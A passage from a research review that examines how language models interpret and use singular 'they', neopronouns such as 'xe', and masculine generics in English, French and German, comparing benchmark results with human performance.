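LingMess failed on "xe" almost as completely as NeuralCoref did. FLAN-T5-xl did nearly as well with "xe" as with "he", and the pronoun's grammatical form affected its scores much more. It resolved 94.3% of subject forms such as "he" and "xe", but 81.9% of object forms such as "him" and "xem". Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model generalised to new pronouns because its training in following instructions included coreference tasks.

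The gap between pronouns was larger in easier sentences with only one person, where FLAN-T5-xl scored 88.2 with "he" but 69.4 with "xe". Gautam and colleagues note that some of their prompts confused the FLAN-T5 models in these sentences, but this does not obviously explain why "xe" scored so much lower. In the two-person sentences, the model got all four pronouns right in only 55.3% of the templates, so the similar averages hide many individual failures. Even so, its results show that at least one language model can interpret a neopronoun.

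### Tasks where the pronoun hardly matters

Brandl and colleagues' second practical test was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They replaced the gendered pronouns in standard test sentences and compared the accuracy of two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R. On 924 English items, mBERT's accuracy fell from 83.33% to 83.23% with "they" (one fewer correct answer) and to 81.82% with "xe" (14 fewer). XLM-R's accuracy fell from 95.13% to 94.81% with "they" and to 94.05% with "xe".

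Replacing full stops with exclamation marks changed accuracy by about as much, so most of these losses are weak evidence about how models handle pronouns. The exception was Danish "høn", which lowered XLM-R's accuracy from 80.19% to 75.48%, or by about 110 of 2,339 items. Brandl and colleagues point out that inference seldom depends on a pronoun. A small loss therefore doesn't show that the models understood the new pronouns. The same caution applies to their Danish coreference test, because it covered many kinds of words besides pronouns. F1 on that test fell only from 0.64 to 0.63 with "de" and to 0.62 with "høn".

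### Is it conservativity?

The argument that models are conservative depends on a contrast with people, and that contrast is weaker than Brandl and colleagues suggest. The Swedish students also slowed down slightly after "hen", so the pronoun affected readers and models in the same direction.

Brandl and colleagues compared the models' perplexity and attention flow with how long readers looked at the pronoun and the noun, and found no meaningful correlation. Without a demonstrated link between the model scores and human reading effort, it is hard to say that models do worse than people on the same scale. The comparison was weak, however, because the data covered only the pronoun and the noun, while *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?* had found the delay on the three words after the pronoun. It would have missed any agreement between readers and models on those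 words.

No human experiment used the same sentences in English or Danish. The translations are also somewhat stiff. "They would have visitors in the evening" is grammatical, but few people would put it that way. Stiff wording makes both the "he" and "they" versions less expected, so much of its effect should cancel out in the ratio. But a change of meaning would not cancel out, and after a sentence about a 70-year-old, an English reader can take "they" to mean the whole household, whereas Swedish "hen" always means one person.

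Rarity is a simpler explanation for most of the perplexity results. The ratios are lowest for "they" and "de", which are common because of their plural use, and highest for the rare "xe" and "høn". The frequency of "hen" in Swedish newspapers corresponds to about 8.7 bits around 2013 and 7 bits in 2018. The estimate for BERT was 9.3 bits if the pronoun accounts for the whole difference and at most 4.7 if it accounts for no more than half. These figures are roughly in the same range, so the model may simply have matched how often "hen" appeared in the text of its time.

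The check is rough because the newspaper counts include many sentences about people whose gender the writer knew. Half the nouns in the experiment also suggested a gender, and "hen" is unlikely after "sister" in ordinary usage. Brandl and colleagues give a single ratio for all the nouns. Separate ratios for "person" and "sister" would have been more informative, since high perplexity after "person" is much harder to justify by meaning.

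Rarity explains the models' difficulty with singular "they" least well. The word is common, and English writers have used it for one person for centuries, which is why Brandl and colleagues found the difficulty surprising. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) reports a similar result from Dev and colleagues (2021), who hid the pronoun and asked BERT to restore it. BERT was accurate for masculine and feminine pronouns but considerably less so for singular "they". However, "they" for a specific person may have been rare in BERT's training text, and both the perplexity sentences and Baumler and Rudinger's named individuals called for that use.

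### Current models compared with people

The most direct recent comparison tests whether models can tell what "they" means in ordinary writing. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people and models to label 174 Reddit comments containing a form of "they". The labels were "plural", for a group; "generic", for a singular expression referring to no particular person, as in "any expert worth their salt"; and "singular", for one specific person, as in "Judith Butler defended their stance". The comments were split fairly evenly between the labels, and the meaning was sometimes clear only from the rest of the thread.

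The 73 human participants were all women aged 20 to 27, a group Hartmann expected to be especially good at the task. Seven were local students, and 66 were native English speakers recruited online, 41 of whom described themselves as skilled in English. Each person labelled 48 comments, and more than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled the full set. Hartmann set the correct answers himself, and a colleague's labels closely agreed with his (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

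| Who labelled the comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single person | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 with web search, the best model | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview with access to the threads | 93.6% |
| GPT-5, able to ask for the thread | 93.1% |
| Majority vote of the 48 students and self-described experts | 86.2% |
| Local students, average | 80.8% |
| The 20 people selected for good performance, average | 78.5% |
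| All self-described experts recruited online, average | 68.5% |

Models have improved quickly at this task. Hartmann got disappointing results when first trying it with GPT-3 in 2022, and a version of Claude Sonnet passed 80% precision and recall only in late 2024. The best person's lead is still larger than it appears in the table, because no model scored above 89.9% on the comments she had labelled.

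Kimi K3 nevertheless did significantly worse on specific singular "they" than on plural "they", on which it made no mistakes. The human participants had little or no such gap and made most of their errors on generic "they". The instructions caused some of those errors by classing "everyone" and "no one" as plural, although they take a singular verb. Accepting "generic" for these items raised the selected group's average only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

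Hartmann also tested whether Kimi K3 was worse than the 20 selected people on specific singular "they". An ordinary test can miss a difference when there are too few data, so he used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a chosen margin. The data ruled out a shortfall of more than two percentage points (p = 0.037). By this measure, the best model interprets the newer use of "they" about as well as the average careful annotator, or better.

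The human average is a lenient standard because many of the online participants paid little attention. Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 self-described experts for poor performance, and some of the 20 people selected may still have been careless. But carelessness lowers scores on every kind of "they", so it cannot easily explain why the model's scores differed between singular and plural "they" while people's did not. That difference is better evidence than the overall scores that the model leans toward established usage. Its size is uncertain because the test seems to have compared only a few runs of one model.

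High overall accuracy can also hide the gap. Most uses of "they" in everyday text are plural, and Hartmann estimated that with this mix Kimi K3 would label 98.6% of cases correctly, compared with 92.3% for the selected people. A disproportionate share of the remaining errors would be in sentences about individuals, including non-binary people. Every model was also told in its instructions that singular "they" exists and was shown examples, which Baumler and Rudinger's systems were not given. A model summarising an article gets no such reminder and might read "they" as plural more often.

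The evidence on neopronouns, which Hartmann did not test, is less encouraging. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, models that had to keep using a pronoun from the prompt were less accurate and varied more between runs with neopronouns than with "he" or "she".

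## Do models use a person's pronouns once they have been told them?

A model can interpret a neopronoun such as "xe" correctly in a text and still write "he" when referring to the same person. Test 3 examines which pronoun a model writes after a text has stated or shown which one a person uses. The models tested in 2023 mostly failed with neopronouns, whereas the best models of 2025 nearly always succeeded in short texts about one person. The models tested on texts about two people had far more trouble, with both established pronouns and neopronouns.

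### Stating the pronouns

*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) introduced the test that several later studies build on. Each item gives a person's name and pronouns, followed by a sentence with a gap. For example, after "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", the model has to complete "___ rarely showed any emotion". The test covers "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. It combines them with 500 first names, ten sentences for each of five grammatical forms, and several ways of stating the pronouns, for a total of 3.8 million items.

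The test is a forced choice. For most models, the researchers put each of the eleven pronouns into the gap in turn and counted the version that the model scored as most likely as its answer. To answer "xe", a model therefore only had to score it above ten alternatives, rather than produce it unaided.

Hossain and colleagues tested 19 models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). On average, the models chose correctly for 75.9% of the items with "he" or "she", 34.2% with "they" and 7.7% with neopronouns. A model that ignored the statement of a person's pronouns would pick "he", "she" or "they" almost every time and score close to zero on neopronouns, so the 7.7% average suggests that the statement had a slight effect. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time, but is a misleading baseline for this reason. The models did best on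 the neopronouns "thon" (18.1%) and "xe" (14.1%) and worst on "vi" (1.0%). In five sample sentences about Aamari, the model GPT-J replaced forms of "xe" with "he", "her", "their" and "his", and got only "xemself" right.

The average for "they" covers a wide range of scores. Meta's OPT model scored 21.2% in a small version and 94.2% in the largest one tested, and LLaMA-7B, also from Meta, scored 92.5%. Some models in 2023 could use singular "they" for a named person more than 90% of the time when the text had stated that pronoun. With neopronouns, however, LLaMA-7B scored only 16.5%.

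The wording of the statement also affected accuracy. Putting the pronouns in brackets after the name, as in "Aamari (they/them)", instead of in a full sentence raised accuracy on "they" from 27.4% to 40.9%, but lowered it on neopronouns from 9.5% to 5.9%. Listing all five forms instead of two roughly doubled accuracy on neopronouns, from 4.8% to 9.4%. The extra forms plausibly help because "xe/xem" alone doesn't show that the possessive is "xyr".

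### Adding examples

Hossain and colleagues ran another experiment that helps to show whether a model that writes "he" for Aamari has never learned "xe" or gives the statement too little weight. They placed solved examples before the question, using names, sentences and pronouns that did not occur in it. The examples could therefore show the model that the answer should match the stated pronouns, but could not teach it the pronoun it needed. These are the results for LLaMA-7B.

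| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on neopronouns | Accuracy on "they" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 66.1% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| 6 | 58.1% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 63.3% | 74.6% |
| 20 | 64.7% | 80.7% |

Two examples tripled the model's accuracy on neopronouns. The model's knowledge of "xe" or "thon" was the same with and without the examples, so much of the original failure must have come from not following the statement of the person's pronouns. It is harder to explain the third of the items that the model still got wrong after 20 examples this way.

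Accuracy on "they" fell sharply with the same two examples, so a prompt that helps with one inclusive form can make a model worse at another. If the researchers drew the pronouns evenly, about 80% of the examples before a "they" item contained a neopronoun, which could have made unfamiliar words look like the expected kind of answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J improved on "they" from 33.4% to 50.9% with two examples.

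### Newer models

Tang et al. repeated the test in July 2025 with five much larger models. They accessed the models through the developers' own interfaces, so the models probably had to write out their answers, and the comparison with the 2023 results is inexact. The table shows their average result for "he" and "she" and their average for the eight neopronouns.

| Model | "he" and "she" | "they" | Neopronouns | Neopronouns, with examples |
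|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 92% | 99% | 98% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 94% | 74% | 94% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 89% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 24% | 31% | 89% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet did at least as well with neopronouns as with "he" and "she". Claude was right every time with "xe" and 90.2% of the time with "he". These two models show no conservativity on this test, which suggests that at least some language models can adopt a pronoun that is rare in their training text.

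The two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did show the older pattern. Qwen-Turbo was 27 percentage points worse with neopronouns than with "he" and "she". Qwen2.5-72B was 13 points worse, and giving it examples removed the gap.

By contrast, a preference for older forms does not explain DeepSeek-V3's failure, because its accuracy was 21.0% with "he", 46.5% with "xe" and 70.0% with "thon". It probably misunderstood the prompt, since its accuracy with "he" reached 77.9% after a few examples. Tang et al. suggest that the model saw less English in training, but a few examples would hardly make up for that.

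The four models other than DeepSeek-V3 averaged 91% on "she" and "he", 89% on "they", 87% on "ze", 81% on "xe", 79% on "vi" and 77% on "e". The order is similar to 2023's, when "vi" was also among the hardest, but the range has shrunk from 75 points to 14. Tang et al. understate this progress by comparing their results with a score of about 75% for ChatGPT on the rarer neopronouns. They attribute that score to the 2023 study, but Hossain and colleagues do not list ChatGPT among their models.

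### Free writing

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* tests whether models keep using a pronoun when they continue a text, which is harder than filling one gap and closer to ordinary use. The researchers gave 22 models 2,200 openings that contained a pronoun and ended in "and", then measured the share of pronouns in each continuation that came from the same set as the one in the opening. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 75% over the eleven pronoun sets, GPT-4o 73%, GPT-4 65%, and the much older GPT-2 22%.

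Claude 4 Sonnet scored over 20 points lower here than in the gap-filling test. Part of the difference could come from real lapses in longer text, and part from how pronouns were counted. The count seems to include every pronoun, so a correct "she" for a second character or a correct "they" for a group would lower the score. Avoiding pronouns also lowers it, although this misgenders nobody and is often a reasonable way to write about someone. Gemini 1.5 Pro used no pronouns in almost half its continuations.

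The index itself is the average of seven scores, and the one based on this test rewards evenness rather than accuracy. It converts a model's accuracies on the different pronoun sets into one number:

score = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean accuracy and σ is the standard deviation. With only two sets, a model with 90% accuracy on one and 70% on the other would score 1 / (1 + 0.1/0.8), or about 0.89. A model with 20% accuracy on both would score a perfect 1 while misgendering most people. The plain accuracies are therefore a better guide to whether a model uses a stated pronoun.

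*Agree to Disagree?* (2025) compared two ways of measuring misgendering, one based on the probabilities a model assigns and the other on the text it writes. It adapted three misgendering datasets so that both methods could be used on the same items, and tested six models. The methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of the items. People who read 2,400 of the generated texts found that misgendering goes far beyond pronouns, in ways that automatic counts miss. For example, a model can use "xe" throughout and still call the person a "businessman".

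### A second person in the text

With only one person in the text, a model can succeed by copying the one pronoun it has seen. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced the term "pronoun fidelity" and a dataset called RUFF that makes copying harder. Here is an example built like theirs:

- Introduction: The plumber was tired because her night had been short.
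- Distractor: The customer was hungry because their lunch had been small.
- Task: The plumber packed up ___ wrenches and left.

The model can choose "her", "their", "his" or "xyr". The wrenches belong to the plumber, so the answer is "her". If the model writes "their", it has repeated the customer's pronoun, which the researchers call a distraction error. If it writes "his", it has probably gone back to the pronoun it would favour without any introduction, which is a bias error. Nobody in these texts announces any pronouns, so the model has to pick them up from ordinary use.

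The main experiments covered BERT-type models and models that predict the next token, as chatbots do. Without a distractor (a sentence about the other person), the best model was right 95% of the time. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five distractors, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell to 37%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four pronouns. MosaicBERT, a BERT-type model several hundred times smaller, still reached 87% in the same test.

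Two people who worked through 600 of the texts, one of them a study author, each got 99.8% right. This shows that the questions have clear answers even with the distractors, but two people are too few to show how ordinary speakers would do with "xyr". A model could get every item right by always copying the first pronoun in the text, but none of the models did so consistently.

Between 74% and 93% of the errors the researchers could classify were distraction or bias errors. In the models that predict the next token, distraction grew with every added sentence until it caused almost 85% of the errors. Larger models were generally more distractible and smaller ones more biased. This matters for conservativity because a bias error usually restores "he", whereas a distraction error can replace a newer pronoun with an older one or, as in the example, an older one with a newer one. *A Mechanistic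 Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examines the models' internal mechanisms to find the cause.

The items without a distractor give a fairer comparison between pronouns. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was highest with "he", significantly lower with "she", and lower still with "they" and the neopronoun "xe". But most BERT-type models and the larger next-token models did worse with singular "they" than with "xe". BERT-large scored 78% with "xe" and 60% with "they", and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reached 96% with "xe". Gautam and colleagues note that people also find "they" hard to process when it refers to a specific individual. Another possible reason is that "they" has a very common plural use that competes with the singular use the model has been told about, while "xe" has only one use.

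### German

German nouns and articles carry gender, which gives a model more clues about which pronoun to use. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) adapted the English test to German in *GRUFF*, using four ways of writing each role noun, shown here for "the vet".

| Noun system | Example | Matching pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der Tierarzt | er |
| Feminine | die Tierärztin | sie |
| De-e, a proposed neutral gender | de Tierarzte | en or xier |
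| Gender star | dier Tierarzt\*in | en or xier |

They tested four BERT-type models and three larger models that predict the next token, including Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Each model chose among the four pronouns in sentences such as "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends").

When this sentence stood alone, all seven models almost always matched "er" to masculine nouns and "sie" to feminine ones. They almost never chose a neopronoun after the two neutral kinds of noun, although the researchers accepted either "en" or "xier". When an introductory sentence had already used the neopronoun, the models could reproduce it, and they stayed as accurate as before with "er" and "sie".

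The near-zero result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because German speakers have not agreed on a pronoun to go with "dier Tierarzt\*in". Some non-binary people use "dey" or no pronoun at all, and the models could choose neither. The three human validators filled in 600 items without a mistake, but all of those items had an introduction, so there is no human score for the sentence alone. The recovery after an introduction is much more informative, because it shows that the models could use a neopronoun they almost never chose on their own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same contrast.

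Adding distractors lowered accuracy for every pronoun, despite the extra gender marking. Across all items with an introduction and zero to five distractors, the models were right 66.5% of the time with "er", 63.2% with "sie", 66.7% with "xier" and 23.5% with "en". Accuracy for "xier" did not differ significantly from accuracy for "er", but the "xier" scores varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 30 points, that this is weak evidence of equal treatment. The deficit for "en" was significant and persisted when the researchers swapped the nouns that went with the two neopronouns, so it comes from the pronoun rather than the noun before it.

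In most errors, the models again repeated the other person's pronoun. This accounted for 72% of Llama 3.3's errors with one distractor and 84% with five.

### Reasoning models

All the models in the German study answered directly, and none had extensive post-training as a chatbot. Mewes and colleagues, citing Gautam's *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), state that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, still barely beat chance on the English task with distractors. Such models might be expected to do better, since the task comes down to noting who uses which pronoun.

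The cited study supports a narrower claim. Gautam tested six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which the company DeepSeek had trained further on answers written by its reasoning model R1. This training raised accuracy by a relative 31%, averaged over six datasets, but left the models just above chance. Chance here is 50%, the rate expected from guessing between the right answer and the distractor, compared with 25% in the earlier English study. The experiment did not include R1 itself or any leading commercial model.

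It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the further training included some instruction training. The sixth, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, had already been trained to follow instructions, and it got worse on MISGENDERED and on the RUFF items without distractors. In a side comparison of Qwen models, ordinary instruction training improved pronoun fidelity more than the reasoning data did.

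The written-out steps show how a model can handle an unfamiliar pronoun. One model had to complete a sentence about Elijah, whose pronouns were "ae/aer/aer". It compared the set with "he" and "him", identified that the gap needed an object form, and answered "aer". Another model, given a person called Keith who uses "co", wrote that the word was related to couples and called Keith "he" throughout its steps. Its final answer was still correct, so scoring only that answer would have missed the misgendering.

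### Failures peculiar to newer forms

A low score with "xe" is evidence of conservativity only if the same model does better with "he" under the same conditions. By this standard, the models' tendency to get distracted is mostly a general weakness, and so is DeepSeek-V3's failure to fill gaps without examples.

Names also affect whether models use the right pronoun. Hossain and colleagues found that models used a stated "he" correctly for 92.1% of the items with typically male names, but for only 34.7% with typically female names. For "she", the figures were 44.2% with male names and 91.4% with female names. Accuracy for "he" with a female name was about as low as the average accuracy for "they". These models favoured the usual pairing of name and pronoun over the stated pronoun, even with long-established pronouns.

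In 2025, a person's name could still affect how a model interpreted their pronoun. Tang et al. also gave models a sentence with a name and a pronoun and asked for the person's most likely gender, based on the pronoun. When a typically female name came with "he", GPT-4o answered "male" 98.2% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet only 41.7%. Treating "male" as the correct answer is questionable, because people who use "he" are not always men, and Hossain and colleagues warn against inferring gender from pronouns. But that objection applies equally to male names, for which Claude answered "male" 98.5% of the time, so it does not explain Claude's lower rate with female names.

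The remaining failures specific to newer forms are concentrated in particular models and words, such as Qwen-Turbo, with its 27-point gap, and German "en", which scored low. Gautam found that some models treated neopronouns as typing errors, which would hardly happen with "she". Since "xier" did much better than "en" in the same sentences, newness alone does not make a pronoun fail. How well a model has learned the individual word also matters, and how it splits the word into tokens may matter too.

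In the simplest version of the task, the leading models of 2025 used new pronouns almost as accurately as old ones. None of these studies covers the models of late 2026, and none tested GPT-4o or Claude on the version that mentions another person, which is closer to a news report or meeting notes. A stronger model might no longer be distracted by the other person, or it might still mix up two people's pronouns in a long document. A model could call someone who uses "xe" by "he" because it mixed up two people or because it favours older pronouns, but only a difference in accuracy between old and new pronouns would show that it favours the older ones.

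## Which gendered forms do models choose when nothing specifies gender?

When a prompt doesn't specify gender, the forms a model uses show its defaults. In French and German, the tested models usually wrote masculine role nouns, and in French they did so about as often as people. The English results are mixed. After a neutral noun such as "athlete", one model gave "he" a much higher probability than singular "they", but in stories about talking animals, six models avoided gender more often than people did. The French and animal studies compare models with people (test 2).

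### Masculine generics in French

Doyen and Todirascu put everyday French questions to three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and three models that anyone can download (Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3). One set had 10,000 prompts without masculine generics, including a question about whether goldfish can survive in mint syrup. The other had 4,556 prompts with masculine generics, such as "Quelles sont les conditions pour devenir sauveteur ?" ("What are the requirements to become a lifeguard?").

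The researchers built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people and searched the answers for these nouns. A masculine noun can refer to a particular man, so they removed prompts and answers with signs of this, such as a person's name. Some nouns have other meanings, like "facteur" (postman or factor), so GPT-4o mini checked each noun in context. Its decisions agreed closely with human annotations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.855).

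On average, 27.57% of the answers to the first set contained a masculine generic, compared with 78.55% of the answers to the second. The first figure depends heavily on which answers are included in the total. An answer about goldfish, for example, may not mention people at all, but it still counts as free of masculine generics, which lowers the percentage even though the model never had to choose a form. The table gives three ways of counting for the first set, with two collections of human answers for comparison.

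| Who wrote the answers | Share of all answers with a masculine generic | Share of answers mentioning people | Masculine generics as a share of nouns for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (lowest to highest) | 26.6–30.0% | 69.1–75.8% | 54.2–58.9% |
| Contributors to Open Assistant, a chatbot project | 22.9% | 73.9% | 64.8% |
| French Wikipedia users | 30.9% | 72.8% | 60.8% |

In the first column, the Open Assistant answers are below all the models and the Wikipedia users' answers are above them. The Open Assistant contributors used masculine generics in fewer answers mainly because they wrote about people less often. Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 31% of their answers mentioned people, compared with 35% to 41% of the models' answers and 42% of the Wikipedia users' answers. Among answers that mentioned people, humans and models did not differ significantly in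 how often they used masculine generics.

The last column is the most useful for judging conservativity because it counts only the places where the writer had to choose a form. Longer answers have more chances to include at least one masculine generic, which affects the first two columns but not the last. By this measure, both groups of people used masculine generics more than any of the models. There is therefore no sign that the models are more conservative than these French speakers, although they do reproduce a form that makes readers think of men.

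The comparison is rough because people and models mostly answered different questions. Fewer than 7% of the prompts in the first set came from the two human collections. The filter for particular men removed 28% to 66% of answers, depending on the model, so even the models were not compared on the same questions. The count of masculine generics also included 409 uses of "homme", which can mean humanity but often means a man.

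### When the question contains a masculine generic

Most of the rise from 27.57% to 78.55% happened because the second set of questions asked about people, such as lifeguards, rather than because models copied the user's wording. About 38% of the answers to the first set mentioned people, compared with about 83% of the answers to the second (both figures are calculated from the published averages). Among the answers that mentioned people, the share with a masculine generic rose much less, from 73% to 95%.

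The prompt's wording probably still had an effect. Masculine generics rose from 56% to 79% of the nouns for people, while neutral nouns fell from 16% to 7%. Some of this shift is hard to avoid, since anyone explaining how to become a "sauveteur" is likely to repeat the word. Without human answers to the same prompts, we can't tell whether the models copied more than a person would.

### Inclusive forms in French

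Inclusive forms such as "il ou elle" (he or she) were very rare. In the first set, they amounted to 0.1% to 0.8% of the number of nouns for people, depending on the model, and to 0.4% and 0.8% in the human collections. Llama 3 8B used them most, often by adding a feminine ending in brackets, as in "vendeur(euse)" for a salesperson. It sometimes got the ending wrong or added one to a noun that did not refer to a person. Neutral nouns were far more common, at 15% to 18% for the models and 15% and 19% in the human collections, and the models mostly used "personne" (person).

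No model used a neopronoun such as "iel" except to explain what neopronouns are. Doyen and Todirascu attribute this to the rarity of neopronouns in training text. The absence is weak evidence of conservativity, because hardly any of the prompts would lead a French speaker to write "iel" either. But it means that people who ask these models everyday questions will almost never see a form that explicitly includes non-binary people.

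The researchers also ranked the models and human-written collections on all three measures together. A model or collection counted as optimal if no other did at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The Open Assistant answers were optimal despite having the highest share of masculine generics, because they also had the highest share of neutral nouns. The ranking therefore shows how writers combine different strategies, but not which model or collection is least biased. Llama 3 8B has a better claim to being the least biased, with the most inclusive forms and nearly the lowest share of masculine generics.

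### German answers, with and without an instruction

Schmidt and Hess, in *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, tested whether a standing instruction changes the forms a model uses in German. They wrote prompts for 50 situations, each in three versions, using a masculine, a feminine or a neutral noun. In English, this would be like asking about the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer. Mistral 7B, a small model, answered all 150 prompts, and a larger Llama model classified each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed. "Mixed" covered pairs and spellings such as "Lehrer\*innen" (teachers).

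In the first run, the model had no system prompt (the general instructions a developer or company gives a model), and only 12% of its 150 answers were neutral or used inclusive forms. Two thirds of the prompts already contained a masculine or feminine noun, so this figure doesn't directly measure the model's default. But even if all 18 neutral or inclusive answers were replies to the 50 neutral prompts, the model used gendered forms in the other 32, or 64%.

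In the second run, the system prompt instructed the model to avoid masculine generics and prefer neutral forms such as "Mitarbeitende" (employees) and "Studierende" (students). The share of neutral or inclusive answers rose to 42%, so more than half were still masculine or feminine. The model therefore mostly failed test 3 (following an instruction). A stronger model might follow the same instruction much better.

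The instruction also reduced the share of answers whose gender matched the prompt, from 47% to 24%. Part of this drop was intended, since a masculine noun in a prompt may have been a masculine generic. But a user who asks about an actress may want an answer about an actress, and the neutrality score still counts a neutral answer as a success in that case. Schmidt and Hess also repeated the classification and got the same result for 99% of the answers, which shows that the Llama model was consistent but not that it was correct.

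### Invented people in German

Models that habitually write masculine role nouns do not necessarily invent male characters. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) gave eight models six German prompts that asked for a text about a person and mentioned no job, hobby or trait. They collected about 2,000 texts from each model and classified the character as female or male where they could.

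Four of the models wrote more often about women, and four wrote more often about men. Claude 3 Haiku wrote about a woman in 93% of the classifiable texts, and GPT-4o mini in 64%. At the other end, Mistral Nemo wrote about a man in 72%. Only some models therefore tended toward men in these results, whereas all six models in the French study tended toward masculine nouns.

Grammatical gender also influenced the choice. The German nouns "die Person" (feminine) and "der Mensch" (masculine) can both refer to a person of any gender, but in GPT-4o mini's texts the character's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender 80% of the time. Assuming each noun appeared in half the prompts, the model wrote about a woman in roughly 94% of the texts after "Person" and 34% after "Mensch". Using a neutral noun in German may therefore not be enough to keep a model from favoring one gender.

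All eight models nearly always wrote about either a woman or a man. Gnadt and colleagues could classify at least 91% of each model's texts this way. Their method had no category for non-binary characters, and German has no settled pronoun for them, so the study cannot show how many of the remaining texts were deliberately neutral.

### What follows a neutral noun

If a model has just read "athlete", it has a neutral noun to build on. Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025), in *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, tested whether the next sentence stays neutral. They adapted French sentence pairs from an experiment on human readers, for example:

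- Singular: The athlete was waiting on the steps. It was obvious that ___ in a really good mood.
- Plural: The athletes were waiting on the steps. It was obvious that some of the ___ were in a really good mood.

The researchers compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" in the singular, and of "men", "women" and "people" in the plural. Other versions began with a gendered noun such as "sportsman" or "sportswoman". The largest English model they tested was Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters.

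In the plural, the neutral word "people" was the most likely word after a neutral noun, but "men" was still three times as likely as "women". In the singular, "he" was the most likely, followed by "she" and then "they". The average probability of "he" was more than eight times that of "they".

Bartl and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully accept "they" as a singular pronoun. The result fits that explanation but does not establish it, because this is test 1 and there is no human comparison for these sentences. Someone describing an athlete waiting on the steps can presumably see the person, and many English writers would then use "he" or "she". A sentence about an unknown athlete would be a better test. The preference for "men" over "women" in the plural is clearer evidence of a masculine default, because writers' habits with visible people do not explain it.

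The German part of the study used one model with 7 billion parameters and eight ways of writing each noun, including the plain masculine and feminine, pairs and the gender star. "Männer" (men) was always more likely than "Frauen" (women) or "Personen" (people), even after a feminine noun such as "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). All the inclusive forms raised the probabilities of "Frauen" and "Personen", and the star raised that of "Frauen" the most.

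When the German model continued 160 of the texts freely, its wording looked much less masculine than its results on the probability test. Inclusive nouns mostly led to neutral wording and paired nouns led to more pairs, often because the model repeated the noun. Repetition was not among the three options in the probability test, so that test measured preferences among words the model might seldom have used. The free continuations are closer to what a user would see, but the evidence is limited because they covered only two sentence frames and only one researcher labelled them.

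Six models together produced 630 continuations in English, all after plural nouns. Continuations that referred back to the same people nearly always kept the first noun's gender or neutrality. So in both languages, a neutral noun tends to lead to neutral wording when the model can choose its own words. The study did not test free continuations in the English singular, where "he" was most likely.

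### Talking animals in English

The largest English study, *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), gives the opposite impression of how often models choose gendered words. It presented six models with the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. The openings used seven animals, from bears to rabbits, and four destinations (a river, a farm, a kitchen and a store), with no clue to the animal's gender.

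The researchers classified 23,800 stories by the pronouns the model used for the animal. In 57% of the stories, the model used a neutral pronoun or only repeated the animal's name. The animal was male in 41% and female in 2%. The last column of the table gives the percentage of gendered animals that were male.

| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
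|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The models differ widely, and few are close to the 57% average. GPT-5.1 wrote about male animals far more often than the older GPT-4o from the same company, so newer models are not necessarily more neutral. Gender also varied by animal. Across all models, 96% of birds were neutral or had no pronoun, while 67% of dogs were male. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories. Changing the destination or the randomness of the output made little difference overall.

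The human figures come from 1,327 readers of the online publication *The Pudding*, who completed a nearly identical story. They saw only the river version, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories alone. In the models' river stories, 65.6% of the animals were neutral or had no pronoun, 31.6% were male and 2.8% were female. People wrote about female animals almost five times as often as the models did. Finkley and colleagues give a ratio of six because they include all four destinations. The models also wrote about male animals somewhat less often than people did, so "masculine bias" here means that male animals greatly outnumber female ones in the models' stories.

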